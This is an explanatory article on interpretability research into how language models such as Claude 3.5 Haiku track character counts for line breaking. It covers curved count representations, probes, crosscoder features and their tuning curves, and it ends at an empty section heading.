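# How a language model counts characters in a line: the curved count representation and the place-cell-like features that tile it

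## The line-breaking task and the tools used to study it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces text by predicting one token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) at a time. Much of the text these models learn from has a fixed line width. Source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often break every line before it passes a maximum number of characters, so a model that predicts this text well has to predict the line breaks too. This small skill depends on the position in the line, which the input does not contain but a researcher can calculate exactly. That makes line breaking a convenient test case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

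*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how line breaking works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the AI company Anthropic, where the researchers work. A manifold is a general mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. The researchers found that the position in the line lies on a curve in a few dimensions of Haiku's internal activity. Ten learned detectors cover that curve in overlapping stretches, somewhat as place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, cover a track. The skill is common. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, in which line breaking in fixed-width text was one of the 400 most prominent skills of a model with only 70 million parameters. Counting towards a limit is also part of other tasks, such as writing sentences of a set length and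 laying out tables in plain text, both of which Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) study in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*.

### What the model has to work out

The *character count* at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. The *line width* is the maximum number of characters a document allows in a line. The *characters remaining* is the line width minus the character count. The line should break when the next word and the space before it need more characters than remain.

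The input includes none of this information. The model receives a sequence of integers, each an index into a fixed vocabulary, and a token's integer carries no information about its length. The model has to learn from its training text that one token is three characters long and another eleven. Counting tokens gives only a rough estimate of the number of characters, since tokens average about 4.5 characters and many are much longer or shorter. Some tokenizers also merge the newline with spaces or other characters, so T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which reruns the task on openly available models, counts any token whose text contains a newline as a line break.

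The width is harder still to infer, because each finished line gives only a range for it. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of the opening of the Gettysburg Address wrapped to 40 characters. The first line stops at 34 characters because the next word, "fathers", would have made it 42. From that line alone, the width could be anything from 34 to 41. The second line is exactly 40 characters long, which leaves only 40 and 41. Gurnee and colleagues do not establish how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such bounds, or how it combines information from several earlier lines.

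*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the task at widths up to 300 characters. The model's first predicted newline was off by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 characters when the context held only one to three earlier lines. The character count depends only on the current line, but the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, so the extra error in short contexts presumably comes mostly from misjudging the width.

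Most of the analysis in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) uses one example, a sentence about engineers choosing a chemical element, wrapped to 50 characters. The archival edition prints two variants of it. In one, the third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called"; in the other, the atomic number is 50. Both beginnings are 42 characters long, which leaves eight characters on the line. Element 50 is tin, and " tin." takes five characters with its space and full stop, so the line can end at 47. Element 13 is aluminum, and " aluminum." takes ten, which would bring the line to 52, so the correct next token is a newline.

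The two variants match in length up to the last token, so the model cannot tell them apart by counting characters. It has to know some chemistry, choose a word it has not yet produced, and compare that word's length with the space left. The first line has 49 characters and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the passage allows any width from 49 to 52. At a width of 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit, so the newline is not strictly required. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

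### The test texts

To take systematic measurements, Gurnee and colleagues removed every newline from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within *k* characters. They used 28 values of *k*, from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. They therefore knew the true character count and line width at every token, and most of the later analyses depend on sorting the model's activity by those labels. The width is constant within each document, and the researchers list documents of varying width, markdown links and LaTeX footnotes among the cases they did not study.

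The researchers tested Haiku on 200 passages, at line widths from 20 to 140 characters in steps of 20. By the third line of a text, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. Even with a perfect count, a model would make some errors, because if it predicts the wrong next word, it can misjudge whether the actual next word fits. The researchers suspect that the mechanism they found is so clean partly because the model does this task so well, so tasks that models do badly may not give equally clean results.

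### The residual stream and attention heads

Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which the tokens of a text pass through a stack of layers. At each token the model holds a vector called the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up by the token's number. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and lets layers pass different information along different directions of the same vector. One direction can therefore carry the character count while others carry the topic or the grammar of the sentence.

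Layers come in two kinds. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one token at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several *attention heads* that operate independently. Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two parts. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current token and $x_j$ for the stream at an earlier one. The head first computes a score for the pair,

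$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j ,$$

and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the *QK map*, for query and key, and it determines where the head attends. The head then adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at the current token. The product $W_O W_V$ is the *OV map*, for output and value, and it determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues developed this account on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the same algebra describes a single head in a large model. In line breaking, the QK map is where position meets width: certain heads, the boundary heads, attend from the current token back to an earlier newline when the line is nearly full.

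### Probes, and why they failed at first

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from the model's activations, the vectors it computes internally. A linear regression probe for the character count predicts the count from the activations' position along a single learned direction. Researchers usually score it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true count that its predictions explain. A logistic probe treats the counts from 1 to 150 as 150 separate classes and learns a direction for each.

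Two other tools describe the shape of a set of vectors. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of what is left, and so on. A typical input here is a set of 150 average activations, one for each character count. If a handful of components hold nearly all the variance, the vectors lie close to a flat space of that many dimensions, though they may trace any curve inside it. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

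$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations. Todd and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that this doesn't show the model uses it. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra report that in two models of roughly 30 billion parameters, a linear readout still recovers the correct count from the activations when the model's own answer is wrong. Researchers therefore add interventions. In an *ablation* they remove a direction or a whole subspace from the residual stream, and in *patching* they overwrite an activation with one taken from other inputs. If the newline prediction then changes as expected, there is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information.

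Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and patching, partly to see whether they could do without learned features. They made little progress and give three reasons. They did not know to treat line width and character count separately, so some of their probes targeted a combination of token position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the width to be present only at newline tokens. Finally, they started with regression probes along a single direction, which are poorly suited to finding a curve.

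This is the team's recollection, and nobody compared the two approaches directly. Later work suggests that the choice of quantity mattered more than the type of probe. T-Tech and Todd and colleagues both found the character count in open models with ordinary linear regression, but they already knew from the Haiku study what to look for.

### Sparse dictionaries and the attribution graph

What got the project moving was a method that does not need a target quantity in advance. Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving the concepts overlapping directions, and the individual neurons then respond to confusing mixtures. A *sparse dictionary* is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. Each unit of the dictionary is a *feature*. Its encoder decides how strongly it fires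 on a given activation, and its decoder is the direction that it writes, scaled by that strength. For an activation vector $a$, the simplest version computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec},$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training then minimizes

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert .$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty, so nearly all features are zero on any one token. The learned features therefore depend on both the model and this tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity.

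Gurnee and colleagues used a *crosscoder* with 10 million features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced this variant of the standard dictionary, which spans several layers instead of one. A concept that persists in the residual stream across layers then needs only one feature instead of one per layer. In the paper's hypothetical example, three persistent concepts take up 13 features in single-layer dictionaries and three in an ideal crosscoder. The crosscoder for Haiku is "weakly causal", meaning that each feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones.

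To see how features produce a particular prediction, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a technique from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, the token embeddings, the candidate outputs and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Each edge gives the size of one node's direct linear effect on another, which is the source's activity multiplied by the weight connecting them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the most influential part of the graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behavior explained. The graphs in that paper hold the attention weights fixed, so they cannot show why a head attended where it did. For line breaking, they would leave out the comparison of position with line width. The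 line-breaking study therefore also uses a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

On the aluminum prompt the graph gives an outline in three steps:

1. Features for the lengths of single tokens feed into features for the character count and features for the line width.
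2. Count and width features together activate features for the characters remaining.
3. Late in the model, the characters remaining combine with the expected next word, and the result favors either the word or a newline.

The most influential feature in the graph is part of the last step. It fires when the next word would overrun the line, and it raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

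A graph of this kind covers a single prompt, and a person still has to work out what its nodes represent. This was slow even with the dictionary. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, and the researchers could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic texts, where they knew the character count and line width at every token.

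## The character count as a curve in a few dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Haiku represents the character count on a curve that bends through about six dimensions, rather than as a number along a single direction. A linear regression probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This is compatible with a curve, because a linear probe can be as accurate on many kinds of curve as on a straight line.

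### What "manifold" means here

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a definition of a *feature manifold* that fits this case. Let $Z$ be the set of values a quantity can take, such as an interval for a date or a circle for a hue. A map $\phi: Z \to \mathbb{R}^p$ assigns each value a vector in the model's $p$-dimensional activation space. The map must be injective, so no two values share a vector, and continuous, so nearby values get nearby vectors. The feature manifold is the set of all these vectors, $M = \phi(Z)$.

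Such an object has two kinds of dimension that are easy to confuse. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold. For the character count it is one, because the count alone specifies the point. The other is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole manifold. A straight wire and a coiled spring both have intrinsic dimension one, but the wire fits inside a line and the spring needs three dimensions.

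Calling the count's representation a manifold is partly a convention, since character counts are whole numbers and the curve is something a researcher draws through 150 separate points. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts more loosely, defining a feature as a metric space (a set with a distance between its members), which covers whole numbers as well as intervals. The paper's continuity condition rules nothing out for the 150 counts, because every map on a finite set is continuous.

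In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes that a feature can be present more or less intensely, and that intensity scales its vector. Each point of the manifold then extends into a ray from the origin, so the count would occupy a two-dimensional surface, something like a cone. By convention, researchers still call it one-dimensional. Gurnee and colleagues read Haiku's activations this way. They project an activation onto the count's subspace, then take the nearest point of the curve as the model's estimate and the length of the projection as its confidence. They did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its counting, so reading length as confidence is a proposal.

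Experiments can test whether the space between the points means anything. Olah's example is the days of the week, whose vectors form a ring in many language models. If "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous representation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found little sign of it. When they pushed the activation for one day up to halfway towards its neighbor, the model's predicted hour for an event moved by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring moved it by one to two hours. They conclude that the days behave like seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle.

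Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous quantities. Once they removed the effect of context, the activations for different weekdays formed separate clusters. In Haiku, by contrast, the logistic probes trained to tell the 150 character counts apart after layer 1 have a root mean squared error of five characters. Activations for neighboring counts must therefore overlap heavily, so separate states for 41, 42 and 43 are unlikely. The weekday study gives some support to the idea that length reflects confidence. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation moved 21 to 27% closer to the center of the ring and barely moved around it.

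### Why a good linear probe does not prove a straight line

The regression probe estimates the count $c$ as $w \cdot x + b$, so it ignores whatever the activation $x$ does at right angles to its one direction $w$. Suppose that the counts lie on a perfect helix,

$$\phi(c) = \left(r\cos\tfrac{2\pi c}{T},\; r\sin\tfrac{2\pi c}{T},\; hc\right).$$

The probe can divide the third coordinate by $h$ and reach an $R^2$ of exactly 1, however wide the coils are. Todd and colleagues found something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B, where two components of the average activations rotate with the count while a third rises almost steadily.

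An $R^2$ this high is weak evidence about the curve's shape, and it does not require the curve to have a straight axis. If 150 counts are spaced equally around half a circle, with no noise, a linear regression on their two coordinates predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, the same as the figure for Haiku. The match is a coincidence, since Haiku's activations are noisy and its curve is not a semicircle.

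An $R^2$ of 0.985 can still leave errors large enough to matter in line breaking, where one character can decide whether a word fits. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43 characters, and the typical error would be about five.

A better test of straightness is to ask what else a linear probe can read. Modell shows that a manifold in $d$ dimensions can be written as

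$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

where the $u_k$ are fixed vectors and the $f_k$ are functions of the value $z$. A linear probe can recover these functions and their weighted sums. On a straight line there is only one such function, the value itself up to scale and shift. On a bent curve there are several. Modell looked for them in Llama 2-7b's activations for the release dates of about 29,500 songs, movies and books. The function that a probe could read best was very close to the year itself, so an ordinary regression would have found it and stopped there. But other functions were readable too, and after a rotation they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

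The same reasoning applies to Haiku's dictionary features. Of the features active on the aluminum prompt, one fires when the count is roughly between 35 and 55, and another when it is roughly between 45 and 65. If the count lay on a straight line, the encoder's linear readout could only rise or fall along it, so a feature could respond to all counts above some value or all counts below it, but not only to a band in the middle.

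### The curve of averages

To see the shape directly, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, then ran PCA on the resulting 150 vectors, one per count. The first six components explain 95% of the variance, whereas a straight line would need only one component. The researchers call the space spanned by these six components the character count subspace. The averages form a twisting curve resembling a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

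Averaging isolates the count under an assumption that Modell states explicitly. The activation must be a sum, $x = \phi(c) + \eta$, where $\eta$ is everything else in the token's vector, such as its meaning and grammar, and is independent of $c$. Averaging over all tokens with count $c$ then gives $\phi(c)$ plus a constant, which does not affect the shape. The independence cannot be exact in the wrapped texts, because a count of 140 occurs only in documents at least 140 characters wide, while a count of 10 occurs at every width. Some of the bending at high counts could therefore reflect the line width, or anything else correlated with long lines.

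The 95% also applies only to the averages, since individual tokens' activations vary for many reasons besides the count. "A few dimensions" is a safer description than "six", because the number depends on the cutoff, the method and the model. Olah warns in Anthropic's updates against treating the later components of such a curve as noise, because they may be essential to the distances between its points. PCA on the weight vectors of the 150 logistic probes is a second way to find the same subspace, and there six components hold only 82% of the variance. In several open models, three components of the averages already hold well over 90%.

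### The argument from resolution

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model stores the character count along a curve instead of a straight line because a curve keeps many counts distinguishable without very long vectors or very many dimensions. Their argument rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

The argument assumes that the model must distinguish adjacent counts over a long range. The task requires this at every point up to the line width, but Haiku's early layers are not that precise. After layer 1, the error is about five characters, so the number of positions the model can distinguish is closer to 30 than to 150. Later layers sharpen the estimate, so the packing problem is real, but it is easier for the early representation.

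If the counts lie on a ray, then $v_c = c\,\delta\,u$ for a unit vector $u$. Adjacent counts are a distance $\delta$ apart, and $\delta$ has to be large enough to stand out from noise. The vector for a count of 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for a count of 1. Gurnee and colleagues call such a range of lengths problematic for transformers, but this is a general judgment about the architecture, and they did not measure it in Haiku.

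A toy construction in the appendix of Gurnee and colleagues' paper illustrates the difficulty. A single attention head starts with all its attention on the last newline, where its output is zero. Each later token takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention and contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to the token's number of characters. The head's output therefore grows along a ray in proportion to the character count, but because attention weights add up to one, this works for at most $1/\alpha$ tokens. A line of 150 characters has about 33 average tokens, which limits $\alpha$ to about 0.03. Each extra character then moves the output by only about 3% of the length of a one-character token's vector. The model could compensate with longer vectors, or with several heads that each cover part of the line.

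A transformer normalizes the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the layer responds to the vector's direction and not its length. Seen from the origin, even an infinitely long straight line spans an angle of at most $\pi$, or 180 degrees. If 150 counts divided that angle equally, each step would span about 1.2 degrees. Equal steps along the line don't divide it equally, though, because steps farther from the origin span smaller angles.

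This is geometrically correct but less decisive than it sounds, because normalization rescales the whole stream and the count is only one part of it. If the rest of the vector is much longer than the count's component, the rescaling hardly depends on the count, and the steps between counts stay almost equal. The actual limit is how long the count's component can be relative to the noise around it.

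The case for bending is easiest to see if that length is held fixed. Let the count's part have a maximum length $r$, measured from its center:

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from $-r$ to $r$ | 1 | $0.013\,r$ |
| Circle of radius $r$ | 2 | $0.042\,r$ |
| Curve that goes around once, twice and three times in three pairs of coordinates | 6 | $0.090\,r$ |
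| A separate orthogonal direction for each count | 150 | $1.41\,r$ |

The six-dimensional curve here is idealized, not Haiku's actual curve. It keeps every point at the same distance from the center and still separates neighboring counts almost seven times as well as the line does. The ends of such a curve must stay apart, or a count of 150 would land next to a count of 1. A helix keeps its ends apart by moving steadily along its axis as it turns.

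Orthogonal directions separate the counts best, but they require one dimension for each count, and the line width would need another set. The count also can't easily share its directions with other features, because sharing works best for features that are rarely active together. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the count's subspace is densely active, since nearly every token has a position in some line. They add that orthogonal directions would make errors in the estimate more harmful. If all counts are equally far apart, mistaking 42 for 43 changes the vector as much as mistaking 42 for 142.

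Bending helps against interference from the other contents of the stream, but it also stretches mistakes in the count along with the count itself, a limit that is missing from the argument. If the model has misjudged the position by five characters, the activation sits near the wrong point of the curve, and curvature doesn't correct that. This may be why the regression probe, which uses a single direction, seems to be about as accurate after layer 1 as the 150-way classifier.

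If the argument is right, a shorter range or a lower precision should need fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the number of characters remaining only below 40, and they observe that it fits mostly into two dimensions. The open models that need only three components for the character count also tend to have less accurate probes than Haiku. Both comparisons fit the argument, but the models and quantities differ in too many other ways for either to be a clean test.

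The curve may also exist for other reasons. An attention head can compare position with line width by rotating one curve onto the other, which requires more than one dimension. The curvature may also have no function. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which circular arrangements of features arise from correlations in the training data. The resolution argument shows that curvature would be useful, but not that Haiku's curve bends for that reason.

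### Removing the subspace and changing the count

To find out whether Haiku uses the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions.

In the ablation, they zeroed the activation's projection onto the top $k$ principal components of the 150 averages at a single early layer. As a baseline, they did the same with a random $k$-dimensional subspace. They then measured the increase in the model's loss, its penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual next token. Removing the count subspace increased the loss by a large amount only where the next token was a newline.

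The random baseline is a fairly weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a handful of random directions usually carries very little of the activation's variance, so removing them should do little harm. A stronger control would have been a subspace that carries as much variance as the count's but represents something else. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is better evidence, because an ablation that damaged the model generally should also have worsened its predictions of ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a subspace found this way could be shared with unrelated features. They consider the risk smaller here because the count subspace is active on almost every token.

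Ablation shows that the model needs something in the subspace, but not that the position along the curve is what matters. The second experiment tests that more directly. It uses the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42. The researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c .$$

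This changes only the part associated with the count and keeps whatever is particular to the prompt, such as the fact that the sentence is about a metal. They did this at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph had position features on both tokens. To keep the two consistent, they set the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called". They then repeated the experiment for a range of values of $c$, once with the entire average vectors and once with only their parts in the six-dimensional subspace.

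The line width is about 50 and " aluminum." takes ten characters, so the model should stop favoring a newline once the substituted count drops to about 40. Gurnee and colleagues found that changing the count within six dimensions was enough to alter the line-breaking behavior. The full average vectors might carry other information that varies with the count, and restricting the change to six dimensions excludes most of it. The experiment covers one prompt, so it shows that the subspace can control the decision but not how reliably it does so across texts.

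Neither intervention tests whether the curvature itself matters. Ablation removes the straight and curved parts of the representation together, and substitution always changes both because it moves the activation from one point on the curve to another. If later layers used only the steadily rising axis of the helix and not its coils, both experiments could have given the same results.

Replacing the model's representation of the count with a point off the curve would test whether later layers depend on the curve's shape. One such point is the midpoint between the average representations for counts of 20 and 60. On a helix, this midpoint has roughly the right position along the axis for a count of 40 but lies away from the coil. If the model treats it like a real count of 40, the coils contribute little to its prediction, but if its predictions become erratic, later layers depend on the bent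 shape.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran this kind of comparison on Llama-3.1-8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages, though not for line breaking. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each concept, then moved the model's activation from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the neighboring values in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighboring values, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of the concept's values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also report that a model's answers change smoothly along fitted curves for colors and temperatures.

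These results make it plausible that bending matters for counts too, but the layer makes a difference. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues moved along the weekday ring at layer 2 instead, the model's behavior changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Haiku's count curve is in its early layers, so the late-layer results may not apply to it.

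The closest evidence for line breaking itself comes from Todd and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its average activations at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix, without any training on the newline predictions. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the three helix coordinates from the retrained model into the original one, the error fell no further than 12.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside those three coordinates, even though the training targeted only the helix.

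## Ten features that tile the curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the count curve through individual dictionary features. On the aluminum prompt, two features in the attribution graph were active on the last word, "called", and seemed to depend on how far along the line a token was. The researchers searched the 10-million-feature dictionary for similar features and found ten, in the model's first few layers, that together cover the whole range of counts.

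### How the search worked

On the synthetic texts, the researchers averaged each feature's activity at each count and kept the features whose averages varied smoothly and widely across counts. A feature for a topic or a part of speech fails this test, because its average activity is about the same everywhere in the line.

A feature's *tuning curve* plots its average activity against the character count, and its *receptive field* is the range of counts over which the feature is active. The two features on "called" have receptive fields of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. These ranges are approximate, since the second feature was active on "called" even though the count there is 42, below its range.

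Each feature's tuning curve rises to a peak and falls again, and each peaks at a different place in the line. The features were selected because their activity varied smoothly and by a large amount with position. A feature that grew steadily more active along the line would also have qualified, so the peaks are a finding about the dictionary rather than a result of the selection. T-Tech ranked the features of openly available dictionaries by how much their average activity varied with position, again without requiring a peak, and found similar peaked curves. One feature for Llama-3.1-8B peaks near 62 characters and one for Google's Gemma-2-9B near 69. In both models, the peaks of the 20 highest-ranked features are spread over nearly the whole line.

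In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths of 30 to 80 characters and looked for features with a prominent peak. They searched a set of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate the model's MLP layers. The peak had to fall between 10 and 70 characters and be 8 to 35 characters wide at half its height. Across the model's 34 layers, 142 features passed, which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider too many because the filter also accepts blunt bumps. The eight cleanest features at layer 20 tile the line much as Haiku's do, and seven of them each follow the tuning curve of a single neuron.

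### Why they looked like "newline" features

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. For a count feature, these are passages of wrapped prose in which the feature is active on a word partway along a line. The words have no meaning or grammatical role in common, so a reader notices the wrapping and concludes that the feature has something to do with newlines. To tell a feature that peaks at 45 characters from one that peaks at 55, a difference of only about two tokens, the reader would have to count characters in many passages.

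Some related features are even easier to mislabel. Line-width features fire on newline tokens, so the label "newline feature" is correct but omits that they represent line width.

On synthetic text, the researchers could plot each feature's activity against the number of characters so far in the line instead of reading through examples. Plotting against the fraction of the line completed would have blurred the peaks across texts of different widths, because 45 characters is most of a short line but less than a third of a long one. The attribution graph helped the researchers choose which features to test and guess what they might be for.

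Automatic labeling has the same weakness. T-Tech compared the tuning curves with AutoInterp descriptions of the same features, written by a language model, and found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the connection with position. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a general reason. When local features with overlapping fields cover a curve, each one shows only a short stretch, so the quantity that varies along the curve is visible only in the whole group. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that better automatic labels, produced with help from AI agents, would have sped up their work.

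### Reading a count from overlapping features

At most character counts, two of the ten features are active. One feature alone leaves the count ambiguous, because its activity rises and then falls, taking the same value at two different counts. The activity of its neighbors resolves the ambiguity, and the relative strengths of the active features narrow the count further.

The following example is illustrative. It uses idealized tuning curves, not measurements from Haiku. Suppose that three features peak at 35, 45 and 55 characters and that each is active up to ten characters on either side of its peak. Within that field, a feature with its peak at $p$ has activity

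$$f_p(c) = \cos\big(9^\circ \times (c-p)\big),$$

and outside it the activity is zero. The second and third features then have the same receptive fields as the two on "called".

| Character count | Feature peaking at 35 | Feature peaking at 45 | Feature peaking at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 53 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

An activity of 0.81 in the middle feature could mean 41 or 49. If the feature peaking at 55 is also active, the count must be above 45. Between 45 and 55 the two activities are the cosine and sine of the same angle, so their ratio gives the count:

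$$c = 45 + \frac{1}{9^\circ}\arctan\frac{f_{55}}{f_{45}}.$$

With activities of 0.81 and 0.59, the angle is 36 degrees and the count is 49. At a count of 50, both activities would be 0.71. The angle depends only on the ratio of the activities, so halving both leaves the count unchanged. Their overall strength can therefore represent something else, such as the model's confidence in its count.

Haiku's tuning curves are less regular than this. Gurnee and colleagues describe the curves' joint pattern as sinusoidal, but the fields differ in width, and at some counts three features are active. The third feature is partly redundant, which helps if the individual activities are noisy.

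Giving each feature a single hill is only one way to divide up a quantity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, most of the dictionaries trained on Llama-3.1-8B represent years with some features that fire every ten years, on a particular last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. Identifying a year would mean combining the two kinds, like the digits of a number, whereas each of Haiku's count features responds to one range of counts.

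### Rebuilding the curve

If the ten features cover the curve, their decoder directions should be enough to reconstruct it. Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the layer 2 residual stream at each token from these ten features alone. They averaged the reconstructions at each character count and plotted the 150 averages in the same six-dimensional subspace as the original curve. The two curves lie close together in the plot, but the researchers do not quantify the error.

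The reconstruction is a real test because the encoder computes the ten coefficients from each activation, and only two or three of them are above zero at a time. Without those constraints, it would be unsurprising for some combination of ten vectors to reproduce a curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. T-Tech ran an easier version in open models by projecting the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected decoders, which automatically uses the best possible coefficients instead of the encoder's. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the projected curve nearly coincides with the full one in the first five principal components. For GPT-2 the gaps are larger, and its position features also have less regular tuning curves.

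Haiku's reconstructed curve has mild kinks near the decoder directions. The illustrative features show where such kinks come from. Write $d_{45}$, $d_{55}$ and $d_{65}$ for the decoders of features that peak at those counts. Between 45 and 55, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \cos\theta\; d_{45} + \sin\theta\; d_{55},$$

where $\theta$ grows from 0 to 90 degrees. This traces a smooth arc from the first decoder to the second. Just before 55, the curve is moving in the direction $-d_{45}$, because the last of that feature's contribution is disappearing. Just after 55, it moves in the direction $d_{65}$, because the next feature is switching on. Unless those two directions happen to agree, the curve turns a corner at $d_{55}$.

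Gurnee and colleagues compare the result to a spline, a curve made of simple pieces that meet at fixed points. Fields that overlap more than in the example would soften the corners, because one feature would still be fading out when the feature two places after it became active. Averaging also softens the corners. Tokens with the same true count do not all have the same estimated count, so each averaged point mixes reconstructions from slightly different places on the curve. The corners may therefore be sharper on individual tokens than in the plot.

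### Wider fields at higher counts

The receptive fields widen as the count rises, which lets ten features cover 150 characters. If every field were 20 characters wide and the peaks were ten characters apart, as in the example, it would take about 15 features to cover that range. The logistic probes show the same widening. A probe trained to recognize a high count responds to a broader range of counts than one trained to recognize a low count. Since the probes are trained separately, with supervision, the widening is unlikely to be a peculiarity of the dictionary.

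A plausible cause is that errors accumulate along the line. If each token's length added an independent error to the running total, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, and the estimate at 120 characters would be about half as precise as at 30. Dividing the far end of the line more finely would then not help. Gurnee and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they note a similar widening in biological perception of numbers.

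The probes' root mean squared error of five characters after layer 1 is consistent with wide receptive fields, as the researchers note, but a noisy estimate could also make narrow fields look wide. Suppose the model's estimates are normally distributed around the true count with a standard deviation of five characters. A feature that fired only when the estimate was exactly 45 would then appear active from about 35 to 55 when its activity was averaged by true count. A tuning curve alone therefore cannot distinguish a broad response from a narrow response to a noisy estimate. However, both features were active at once on "called", which is evidence that the fields do overlap on individual tokens.

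The error also limits how much the features' exact strengths reveal about the count. In the illustrative example, knowing only which two features are active narrows the count to a ten-character stretch, and guessing the middle of it gives a typical error of about three characters, already less than the five-character error in the estimate. So at this early stage the precise ratio of strengths probably adds little on any one token, at least where the fields are as narrow as 20 characters. The ratio matters more at high counts, where the fields are wider, and in later layers, where the estimate is sharper. But the five-character error is an average over the whole range, and the error at low counts may be smaller.

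### Other quantities with the same arrangement

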